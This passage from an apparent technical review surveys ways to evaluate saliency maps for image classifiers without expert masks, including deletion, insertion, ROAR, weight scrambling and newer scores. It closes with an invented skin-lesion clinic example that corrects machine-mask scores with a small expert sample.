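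The RISE paper uses both tests to evaluate its own saliency method, also called RISE. The method runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and scores each pixel by the network's average confidence when that pixel is visible. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, RISE did better than Grad-CAM on both tests, with a deletion area of 0.108 against 0.123 and an insertion area of 0.727 against 0.677. These results are weaker evidence for RISE than they seem, because it builds its maps from much the same kind of measurement as the tests use. The paper also reports that scores were better for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16, a weaker classifier, but this is true only of insertion. All four methods had better deletion scores with VGG-16, perhaps because its confidence falls more easily.

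Deletion and insertion also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion because they restore more of the useful secondary detail. The paper prefers deletion, arguing that the edited images stay closer to the original. That is true for the first few steps, but deletion is also the test on which the paper's own saliency method does best.

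### Retraining after removal

A network trained only on complete photographs may fail on a damaged one, regardless of which part is damaged. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on pictures damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was therefore still there, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such pictures.

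Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), makes that retraining part of the test. The evaluator makes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the 10% of pixels ranked most important with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the result and measures its accuracy. The evaluator repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Replacing pixels in the order given by a good saliency method should lower accuracy more than replacing them in random order.

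Hooker and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data with 16 input numbers, of which only 4 carried information about the label. They removed the numbers in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until the 12 useless numbers were gone.

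On three collections of photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better than random, but ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did not.

Retraining takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets, including some for a reverse test that keeps the top pixels, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed only 120 runs for eight methods, five removal levels and three repeats, but even that was too many for ImageNet, so the researchers used the small images of CIFAR-10.

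ROAR also measures something slightly different from faithfulness. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR scores a series of new networks, so it measures which features matter in the dataset more than which ones matter to the network that the maps explain. Suppose a COVID-19 classifier relies on the laterality marker, and a faithful map highlights it. After the evaluator removes all the markers, a new network can learn some other difference between the two X-ray collections. Its accuracy barely falls, and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a good ranking. They test several removal levels so that they can see a sudden drop in accuracy when the last redundant feature is removed, but that helps only if the map ranks the other features highly too.

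Smooth maps also have an advantage. A retrained network can infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but a missing block is much harder to infer. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM scored slightly better under ROAR than the paper's own method, which produces more detailed maps. Smoothing those detailed maps closed the gap, although smoothing adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. This bias may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels.

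### Better fill-in, whole regions and attention masking

Several cheaper tests keep the original network and try to make the removal itself less disruptive.

ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the edited area harder to notice, so its shape is less likely to reveal the class. With a fixed colour, removing the pixels of a perfectly highlighted bird leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. ROAD measures the original network's response, so it needs no retraining, though the fill-in takes extra computation. But averaging neighbours can't produce a realistic background for a large gap, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD too.

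IROF, a test that Rieger and Hansen published in 2020, removes regions instead of pixels. Software divides the image into regions of similar colour, and the evaluator replaces them one at a time with the average colour, starting with the region that has the highest average saliency. The test therefore measures whether the map ranks regions correctly, and it can't distinguish two maps that differ only within a region. It needs one run of the network per region.

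Some evidence suggests that removing regions rather than single pixels makes results more stable across fills. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues repeated several tests with black, white and two kinds of random fill. When the test removed square patches, the rankings of saliency methods under different fills correlated above 0.85. For the pixel-by-pixel deletion test, some correlations were below 0.2.

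In a vision transformer, the evaluator can remove image patches without putting anything in their place. The patches exchange information through a mechanism called attention, and attention masking blocks the removed patches from that exchange. The evaluator then measures how the network responds to the remaining patches. This takes about as much computation as ordinary deletion, but it requires access to the network's internals and doesn't work for convolutional networks. A transformer trained only on complete images may also respond oddly to a few isolated patches.

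### Four kinds of removal in breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared attention masking with three fixed fills as ways of removing image patches. The researchers trained a vision transformer to classify MRI scans of single breasts as malignant, benign or free of lesions, and tested saliency methods on 116 scans. They removed patches in steps of 5% and recorded the network's confidence at each step.

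They tested seven saliency methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the transformer's attention weights, so they give the same map for every class. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine attention with gradients for a particular class. The other two were Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each feature by its own gradient instead of using an average gradient. The researchers ran all four kinds of removal only on the five class-specific methods. These are the deletion areas, averaged over the three classes, with lower values better:

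| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beat a random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead was 0.176. The black and white values lay far outside the range of real scans, so even a few patches could have ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. The random order's score of 0.355 fits that explanation, because a network that gives every damaged scan the same three probabilities would average exactly 1/3 over the three classes.

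The researchers conclude that rankings depend strongly on how the evaluator removes patches, but the table supports a weaker claim, that the choice of removal mainly changed how clearly the methods beat a random order. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM were always the best of the five methods, and HiResCAM was always the worst. Gradient attention rollout was just ahead with black patches and Grad-CAM with the next two fills, but their confidence intervals overlapped each time. GMAR and Grad-SAM also swapped places by tiny amounts.

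GMAR's result with attention masking is uncertain because the paper reports 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another. The 0.412 may be a copying error, since both the value and its confidence interval are identical to Grad-SAM's. At 0.445, GMAR would fall behind HiResCAM.

To compare all seven methods fairly, the researchers made versions of the class-specific maps that averaged over the three classes. This had a larger effect than changing the fill. Grad-CAM's deletion area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, the worst of the seven, while last-layer attention scored 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage had apparently come from explaining a specific class. The ranking also depended on the measure used. For the original class-specific maps, Grad-CAM had the best insertion area, 0.637 against 0.621 for gradient attention rollout, but gradient attention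 rollout did better over the first 30% of deletion.

The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans and detected 53% of the malignant cases. The researchers argue that a saliency map should be faithful to a network however accurate the network is. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the same methods would do best on a more accurate network, which the researchers say remains unclear.

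### Scrambling the network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency methods by changing the network instead of the image. As Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) explain in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps shouldn't look like those of the trained network. The evaluator scrambles the weights one layer at a time, usually starting from the output, and measures how similar the new map is to the original. In a second version, the evaluator trains another network on randomly shuffled labels and compares the two networks' maps. Scrambling weights takes little compute, while the second version requires a full training run.

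If a map barely changes, it probably reflects the image more than what the network learned. An edge detector is the extreme case, since its output doesn't change at all. But a map that does change isn't necessarily faithful. Stassin and colleagues included random maps in their comparison, and these ranked well on this test because they were different every time.

Later researchers have disputed both ways of reading the results. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the classification task can make maps look similar before and after scrambling, and that some of the 2018 conclusions may be artefacts of the tasks Adebayo and colleagues chose. For example, if the image is a white digit on a black background, methods that multiply by the pixel values will trace the digit however different the two networks are.

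Binder and colleagues (2023) object to using the test to rank methods. Scrambling only the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact, and features with large values in those earlier layers tend to keep a strong influence on the output. Even a faithful map should then change only partly, so the method whose map changes most isn't necessarily the best. The test can still flag maps that stay the same after complete scrambling, which need an explanation, ideally from a second task with varied backgrounds. Among methods that pass, the amount of change is weak evidence of which is better.

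### Four measures from 2019

*Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth* (Zhang and colleagues) proposed four measures, all of which are lower for better maps. Below, $a$ is a saliency map, $\lVert a\rVert$ is its length as a vector, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. Dividing by $\lVert a\rVert$ removes differences in scale.

The first compares the map with Shapley values. A pixel's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the evaluator adds pixels to an average-coloured image in every possible order. Computing this exactly is impossible for a real photograph, and estimates for single pixels are noisy. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare totals over a set $S$ of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring pixels, where the noise partly cancels out:

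$$M_{\text{pixel}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|S|}\left|\frac{\sum_{i\in S} A_i}{\lVert A\rVert} - \frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{\lVert a\rVert}\right|\right]$$

Here $A$ holds the estimated Shapley values. If $S$ has three pixels and the two totals are 1.2 and 1.5, the bias is 0.1. A map that shuffles the values of pixels within $S$ gets the same score, because the measure uses only the totals. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on several older networks, ahead of DeepSHAP, which is designed to approximate Shapley values. This suggests that the measure doesn't simply favour methods built on the same theory. Still, the measure treats one definition of importance as correct, and the Shapley values are estimated from images with missing pixels.

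The second measures how much of the network's internal response the map leaves unexplained. The evaluator removes the lowest-scoring pixels that together hold 5% of the saliency, which was about 30% of the pixels on average. The score is the change in the features $f$ of the last convolutional layer, divided by how far an ordinary image's features are from the average image's:

$$M_{\text{feature}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde f - f\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \bar f\rVert}$$

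where $\tilde f$ comes from the edited image and $\bar f$ is the average. A score near 0 means that the removed pixels hardly mattered. LIME usually did best, but even its score was 0.89 for one network on CIFAR-10, and the plain gradient scored 1.13. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high values to noisy maps, which spread the removed pixels over the whole picture and destroy its context. This is the problem of unfamiliar images again, and it may explain why LIME, which scores whole patches, had an advantage.

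The third measures stability. The evaluator covers half of the image, makes a new map $\hat a$ and compares it with the old one on the visible half $V$:

$$M_{\text{non-robust}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\lVert a\rVert}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in V}(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}\right]$$

For ResNet-50 on PASCAL photographs, guided backpropagation scored 0.258, Grad-CAM 0.308 and LIME 1.538. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a map is good. A fixed blob in the centre would get a perfect 0, but a faithful map has to change if the network switches from using the marker to using the lungs once the marker is covered. Guided backpropagation maps also barely changed in BAM when the pasted dog became less important to the network.

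The last is the distance between the maps of two saliency methods, $a$ and $b$:

$$M_{\text{mutual}} = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert \frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert} - \frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert}\right\rVert$$

The distance between two maps is 0 if they differ only in scale and about 1.41 if they highlight completely different pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepSHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed closely. Zhang and colleagues concede that methods can agree and all be wrong. The three methods are also mathematically related, which makes their agreement less informative.

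Of the four, only the first directly measures whether the saliency values are right, and it excludes any method that doesn't produce negative values.

### A score that rewards small maps

In *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) argue that deletion and insertion don't penalize a map for highlighting too much. They show two maps of the same handwritten digit, one covering about 25% of the image and the other 89%. Both have an insertion score of 0.986 and a deletion score of 0.118.

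Their alternative, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), first turns the map into a highlighted region with a threshold. A base score combines two differences in accuracy. One is the network's accuracy when it sees only the highlighted region, minus its accuracy when it sees only the rest. The other compares showing and hiding the top-ranked pixels within the region, averaged over all higher thresholds. The final score subtracts the share of the image that the region covers:

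$$\text{MSI} = \text{base score} - \text{share of image highlighted}$$

The two digit maps have nearly equal base scores, 0.864 and 0.868, but their MSI is 0.617 and −0.019.

Penalising extra area seems right when that area is irrelevant, but a network may use most of an image, and a faithful map would then lose points for its size. The threshold also makes the score depend on exact saliency values. With a threshold of 0.5, squaring a map turns a value of 0.6 into 0.36 and drops that pixel from the region, even though the order of the pixels is unchanged. Singh and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that gives the highest MSI for each network and dataset, which adds another choice that can favour one method.

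### Maps optimized for the test

The same paper introduces a saliency method, LAX, whose training objective approximates MSI. A small added network produces a map that dims the less important pixels, and the original network classifies the dimmed image. Training rewards correct answers and concentrated maps. LAX had the best MSI on a set of handwritten digits, at 0.582 compared with 0.128 for the next-best method.

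Results on CIFAR-10 show that the scoring rule can change which method ranks higher. With a convolutional network, Grad-CAM had a higher base score than LAX (0.374 against 0.345) and a much better (lower) deletion score (0.384 against 0.581). LAX had the higher MSI (0.007 against −0.225) entirely because its maps were smaller. Singh and colleagues suggest that the pictures contain several informative regions, any of which may be enough for the network. That could well explain LAX's poor deletion score, but it doesn't show that the smaller map is more faithful.

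Optimization can also produce a map that passes a test without explaining the decision. Gupta and colleagues point out that the positions of the grey pixels themselves carry information. In one of their examples, a network assigned a picture a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog", yet a map they optimized for "frog" had an insertion area of 0.71. An evaluator who saw only that score would conclude that the map marked strong evidence for a frog. LAX may have the same problem, since its training rewards any mask that leads to the correct label.

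Gupta and colleagues propose testing every label. If $f$ is the network's probability for a label on the full image and $g$ is the insertion area for that label's map, their two scores are, apart from a small correction for very low probabilities,

$$\text{completeness} = \min\left(\frac{g}{f},1\right) \qquad\qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left(\frac{f}{g},1\right)$$

In a photograph that the network labelled "desk" with probability 0.67, one map had an insertion area of 0.65 and a completeness of 0.97, while another had 0.43 and 0.64. The frog map has perfect completeness but a soundness close to 0. Measuring soundness can identify methods that justify any label, but it requires a map for each label and still uses grey pixels.

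Elisha and colleagues have a different objection to testing one class at a time. Deletion can show that a region matters for "husky" without showing that it separates huskies from shih-tzus. For one of their scores, they remove the pixels that a map highlights as the reason for choosing one class over another, then subtract the first class's probability from the second's. If "husky" falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and "shih-tzu" rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the difference goes from −0.7 to 0.2, which is good evidence that the region distinguished the two.

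### How far the measures agree

Stassin and colleagues compared 14 evaluation measures on nine saliency methods, using 2,000 ImageNet images with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one. They also scored three dummy maps: random values, the output of an edge detector and a centred blob. To compare two measures, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the methods identically and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

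Measures of faithfulness agreed least. No pair was significantly correlated across all the networks and datasets. Deletion and a measure that adds pixels in order of increasing importance had a correlation of −0.67 with white fill, so they disagreed about which method was better in roughly five out of every six pairs. With another fill, the correlation was −0.01. By contrast, two measures of how concentrated a map is had correlations of 0.94 to 1, so one is nearly redundant.

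The results for the dummy maps are more worrying, because these maps contain no information about the network. Every faithfulness measure ranked at least one of them well for some network or dataset. Deletion ranked the random map well with ResNet-50, probably because scattered black pixels disrupt the prediction so much. Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, found a similar problem with brain scans and chest X-rays. When they restored the highest-scoring pixels to a blurred image and recorded the network's confidence, random maps sometimes beat established methods.

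Deletion and ROAR may have opposite biases. Deletion tests the original network, whose score drops quickly when the removed pixels are scattered. ROAR trains a new network, which can fill in scattered gaps, so smooth maps do better. Conflicting results from the two methods could therefore come from how scattered or smooth the maps are instead of how faithful they are. In the brain MRI study by Akter and colleagues, insertion and deletion gave conflicting results about whether the network with better localization had more faithful maps.

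Some evidence supports these tests. Elisha and colleagues used black pixels by default and report the same trends with blur, noise and several other fills. In the breast MRI study, the same two methods were best under all four kinds of removal. Gupta and colleagues note that trained image networks usually continue to work on masked images. The drop to 0.5% that Hooker and colleagues measured was on pictures that had lost 90% of their pixels at random, whereas the masks that saliency methods produce are often smoother and leave whole parts of an object visible.

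Low correlations between different families of measures aren't a fault either, since stability, concentration and faithfulness are separate properties. But that doesn't explain low correlations among measures that are all meant to test faithfulness. Stassin and colleagues recommend repeating faithfulness tests with several fills and comparing mainly methods whose maps have a similar texture, because otherwise sparse gradient maps usually score best.

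## Carrying out an evaluation when no expert masks exist

The following example, with an invented clinic and invented numbers, shows how the tests can be used together. A clinic has a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, and it wants to compare three saliency methods (Grad-CAM, LIME and Integrated Gradients). It has 1,000 test images, two from each of 500 patients, all with class labels but no masks.

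### Writing down the claim

The clinic starts by writing down the claim it wants to test, because "the maps are good" could mean at least three things.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The map finds the lesion | Score the map against a mask of the lesion |
| The map shows what the network used | Change the highlighted pixels and record the output |
| The network uses the lesion | Replace the lesion with plain skin, then replace an equal area elsewhere, and compare the effects |

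The last test doesn't involve a saliency map. It needs a mask, but only to choose which pixels to replace.

None of these tests measures whether the maps help people. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation in an experiment with 166 participants. Guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores, but Grad-CAM helped participants most in judging what the classifier would get right. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the methods. The clinic would need to test the maps with its doctors before claiming that they help.

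### Choosing a reference and checking it

The clinic needs lesion masks for the first claim. Some datasets already contain enough information to make masks. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) built a mouth region from two marked points on each face and separated handwritten digits from their black background by brightness. Brightness might work for a dark mole on pale skin, but not for a pink lesion, so the clinic uses a promptable segmentation model.

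In the tests described earlier, text prompts alone gave poor masks of skin lesions, and boxes gave much better ones. An assistant therefore draws a box around each lesion, which takes about two hours at seven seconds per box. The clinic tests its prompts on 20 other photographs and then keeps the settings fixed.

A dermatologist then outlines the lesion in 50 images drawn at random from the 1,000, without seeing the machine masks or the saliency maps. Comparing the two sets of masks would reveal a serious mistake, such as outlining only the darkest part of each lesion. If the clinic changes its prompts after this comparison, it will need a new random sample, because it will have fitted the prompts to these 50 images.

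### Correcting the machine masks with a small expert sample

With machine masks, the Grad-CAM maps have a mean mass accuracy of 0.52 over the 1,000 images. On the 50 images with both kinds of mask, the score is on average 0.07 lower with the expert mask than with the machine mask. The machine masks tend to include a rim of healthy skin, and any saliency there counts as correct. Subtracting the average difference gives a corrected mean of 0.52 − 0.07 = 0.45.

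In symbols, $x_i$ is the score of image $i$ against its machine mask, $y_i$ is its score against the expert mask, $T$ is the number of images, and $E$ is the random sample of $n$ images with both masks. The corrected mean is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} x_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in E}(y_i - x_i)$$

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, which dates from the 1970s. It still appears in work on official statistics, such as *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026). In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to many quantities besides averages and note that their formula for the mean is the difference estimator. Mozer (2026) sets out the equivalence in detail in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*. If the expert sample is random, the corrected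 mean has no systematic error, however bad the machine masks are.

The precision of the corrected mean depends on how much the differences $y_i - x_i$ vary. In the clinic's sample, they have a standard deviation of 0.14, so the standard error is $0.14/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.02. The 50 expert scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, so their average alone would have a standard error of about 0.035. The clinic would need about 160 expert masks to get the same precision as the corrected mean without machine masks.

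This estimator suits the problem well, but saliency studies don't appear to have used it. Outside saliency research, *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (2024) applies it to evaluating search systems, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same approach to reduce the need for human annotation.

The correction can make the estimate less precise if the machine masks are poor. Suppose both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 but a correlation of only 0.3. The differences would then have a standard deviation of about 0.30, and the corrected mean would have a standard error of 0.042, larger than the 0.035 from the expert scores alone. When the two standard deviations are equal, the correction improves precision only if the correlation is above 0.5.

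*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the machine scores less weight when they predict the expert scores badly. Its intervals are guaranteed to improve on those from the expert scores alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that the guarantee holds only for large samples. With 50 expert masks and normally distributed scores, the correlation between machine and expert scores must exceed $1/\sqrt{48}$, or about 0.14, for the weighted version to help. They also found that choosing the weight and computing the mean from the same images can make the interval too narrow. If the clinic's machine scores vary as much as its expert scores, their correlation is about 0.84, so the simple version is good enough.

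Each saliency method needs its own correction. LIME highlights patches that often follow the edge of the lesion, so the extra rim of skin affects its score less. On the expert sample, its score falls by only 0.03 when expert masks replace the machine masks. Subtracting that from its machine-mask mean of 0.46 over all the images gives 0.43. With each method corrected separately, Grad-CAM's lead over LIME shrinks from 0.06 to 0.02. If the clinic had applied one pooled correction to both methods, the lead would have stayed at 0.06.

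Mozer describes the same error in experiments that compare a treatment group with a control group, and shows that a larger expert sample doesn't reduce it. Correcting each saliency method separately requires no extra annotation, since the same 50 masks can be used to score all of them. Comparing malignant with benign lesions takes more annotation, because each group needs enough expert masks of its own.

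### Running the tests and reporting them separately

The clinic scores a centred blob and a uniform map the same way it scores the saliency maps. For the deletion test, it divides each image into small squares and removes them in order of average saliency, so that the test is the same for fine and coarse maps. It also repeats the test with a second fill. The last column of the table shows how much smaller the deletion area is than when the squares are removed in random order.

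| Map (illustrative results) | Mass accuracy, machine masks | Average change with expert masks | Corrected mass accuracy | Deletion: lead over random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | −0.07 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Centred blob | 0.46 | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Uniform map | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

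Grad-CAM scores more than twice the chance level of 0.21. But most of the lesions are near the centre, so the centred blob scores almost as well. Grad-CAM's advantage is clearer in the deletion test.

Combining the two results into one score would hide this difference. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Compact IoU, report scores that use annotations separately from scores that don't. Of the four models they compared, the one whose concept maps had the lowest IoU (4.65%) also had the smallest average drop in confidence when they masked the images with those maps (0.55%, compared with 7.30% for the model with the highest IoU).

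The clinic also tests whether the network uses the lesion. Replacing the lesion with plain skin lowers the probability of the predicted class by 0.30 on average, and replacing an equal area elsewhere lowers it by 0.05. The network generally depends on the lesion, but it could still rely on a shortcut in some photographs.

### Reading overlap and deletion together

In the next table, high overlap means a score clearly above the centred blob's. A strong deletion effect means the class probability falls clearly faster than with a random order or the blob.

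| Overlap | Deletion effect | What the pair suggests | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | The map finds the lesion, and the network probably uses it | Change only the background, to look for other evidence |
| High | Weak | The map is plausible but unfaithful, or the network has other evidence to fall back on | Show the network only the highlighted region, then remove the whole lesion |
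| Low | Strong | The network may use a shortcut, or the mask may be wrong | Check the mask, then add the highlighted feature to other images |
| Low | Weak | The map may be uninformative, or the evidence may be spread over the image | Scramble the network's weights, and test the method on a planted feature |

The clinic's Grad-CAM results fall between the first and third rows, because the deletion effect is strong but the overlap is barely above the blob's. An average like this could come from a mixture of images, where the saliency is on the lesion in some and on something else in others. The clinic therefore has to look at the images individually.

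### Comparing overlap with correct and incorrect predictions

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, sort images by how the map overlaps with the mask and whether the prediction was correct. They measure overlap with IoU, precision and recall. This gives eight cases:

| Overlap | Correct prediction | Incorrect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
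| High precision, low recall | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High recall, low precision | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

A confuser can reveal a questionable label. In one ImageNet photograph, the saliency map covered the vehicle and the network predicted "motor scooter", but the official label was "moped". In a case of sufficient context, the network correctly predicted "snowmobile" and the map highlighted the rider's helmet.

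The researchers spent 30 minutes exploring a melanoma classifier with a dermatologist, using LIME maps and existing lesion masks. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 82%. The dermatologist began to trust it after seeing human-aligned cases, and found some context-dependent cases interesting because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a lesion. But for many correct predictions, the maps highlighted surrounding skin or artefacts, and the artefacts occurred only in benign images. After seeing these cases, the dermatologist concluded that they would discard the model.

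That may have been the right decision, but it relied on the LIME maps being faithful. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their method would also give misleading results if a map were unfaithful. Changing the artefacts and recording the predictions would have given stronger evidence.

The clinic can do this with its own images. It finds 90 correct predictions for which less than 10% of the Grad-CAM saliency is inside the mask. Someone checks the masks first, since a bad mask can also cause low overlap. In another *Shared Interest* case study, on beer reviews, low overlap led a researcher to find incomplete and incorrect annotations.

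The clinic's masks are fine, but 70 of the 90 photographs show a coloured sticker beside the lesion, and all 70 lesions are benign. When the clinic pastes a sticker into 100 photographs of malignant lesions, the network's average probability of "malignant" falls from 0.80 to 0.55. Pasting in a patch of skin of the same size lowers it only to 0.78. The network appears to use the sticker as a shortcut, so the maps with low overlap correctly highlighted it.

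Bang and colleagues compare whole networks by averaging overlap over a dataset and reporting it beside each network's accuracy, without separating correct from incorrect predictions. In one test, they added a coloured square to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network on pictures in which the colour matched the digit, and another on pictures with random colours. Both were at least 98% accurate when the colours matched, but the brightest pixel of the gradient map was on the digit in 70% of pictures for the network trained on random colours and in 5% for the other.

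They also trained a network to detect smiles using photographs in which black hair almost always went with a smile. It was 93.6% accurate on similarly biased test images, slightly better than a network trained on balanced data (91.8%). Its Grad-CAM maps never peaked on the mouth, while the balanced network's did in 26% of images.

A third experiment makes this result harder to interpret. Bang and colleagues trained three networks on the balanced data, and all were 92% to 93% accurate. The peak was on the mouth in 84% of images for one network, 39% for another and 0.2% for the last. By this measure, the last network looks almost as bad as the biased one, even though it learned from balanced data. Its maps mostly highlighted the nose and other parts of the face. Low average overlap is therefore a reason to investigate a network, but not proof of bias.

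In a larger comparison of 195 ImageNet classifiers, some accurate networks had low overlap and some less accurate ones had high overlap. Overlap also didn't predict how well the networks adapted to a second dataset.

### How much the results could vary

Two photographs of the same patient are likely to have similar scores, so the clinic has less information than 1,000 independent images would give. If the two scores correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the mean score is 22% larger than it would be if the images were independent.

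The clinic can account for this by resampling patients. It draws 500 patients at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean from both photographs of each. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results forms a confidence interval. For the corrected mean, it resamples the patients with expert masks separately from the others and recalculates the correction each time. Separate resampling keeps the expert sample roughly the same size. The report should also name the method used for each interval, because André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that researchers in the field know little about how different methods behave.

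Resampling patients doesn't show how the results would vary if the clinic retrained the network. This hardly matters for a claim about the network it plans to use. But a general claim about Grad-CAM and skin-lesion classifiers requires several networks trained from different random seeds, since the three smile detectors differed so much. Akter and colleagues kept all of a patient's brain scans in the same test group but used a single seed, so they couldn't measure this variation.

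Some differences are too small to rank the methods. Grad-CAM's corrected lead over LIME is 0.02. To find its uncertainty, the clinic subtracts one method's correction from the other's on each of the 50 expert images. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.12, so the lead has a standard error of about 0.017 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.05. The interval includes zero, so the clinic should report a tie. Machine masks alone would have given a seemingly decisive lead of 0.06, with a standard error below 0.01, but most of that lead comes from the rim of healthy skin.

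Integrated Gradients is well behind, but some of that gap may be because its maps highlight scattered pixels. Boggust and colleagues found that continuous regions often get higher overlap scores than scattered pixels, and they advise against comparing scores across saliency methods. That advice seems too strict when the table includes baselines, but the finding is a good reason not to reject Integrated Gradients on overlap alone. Its weak deletion result is better evidence against it, because that test used the same squares for every method.

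### When no expert could draw the region

Suppose the clinic trains a second network on photographs taken before treatment to predict whether each patient will respond to a drug. Nobody knows which part of a photograph predicts the response, so a dermatologist can't draw a mask. The clinic can't claim that the map highlights the right region, but it can still run the deletion test.

The clinic can also test several candidate regions. A segmentation model can outline the lesion, its border, the surrounding skin, any hair and any stickers. The clinic measures how much saliency falls on each region, then changes each region and records the effect on the output.

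The size of a region affects the result. Bang and colleagues compared their smile detectors' maps with five parts of the face, and the maps peaked on the skin in over 99% of images for all three networks, largely because the skin region contained most of the others. An evaluation therefore needs to compare each region's share of the saliency with its share of the image, and each change with a change of the same size elsewhere.

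People can also explore regions without first deciding which one is correct. With a tool by Boggust and colleagues, a user marks part of a photograph and gets a list of the classes whose saliency maps match that part best. Marking a hat brought up "sombrero" and "cowboy hat", and a stone wall brought up "cliff". This can suggest what a network has learned, but the listed classes needn't include the one it predicted. The tool is also less useful for the clinic's network, which has only two classes.

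The clinic can test the saliency methods themselves by adding a small mark to the same photographs, as in the watermark test, and training a copy of the network that has to rely on the mark. A method that can't find the mark is a poor choice for finding unknown evidence in similar photographs, though a method that finds it might still miss something fainter.

A network can use evidence that has no specific location in the image. For example, if patients who responded to the drug mostly came from a hospital with warmer lighting, the network could use the overall colour of the photograph. A map that highlighted one part of the skin would then be misleading, even if removing that part changed the prediction. The clinic can test for this by changing the colour balance, brightness or sharpness of the whole image. If the prediction changes substantially, the clinic should report that effect alongside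 any heatmap, because the heatmap can't show it.
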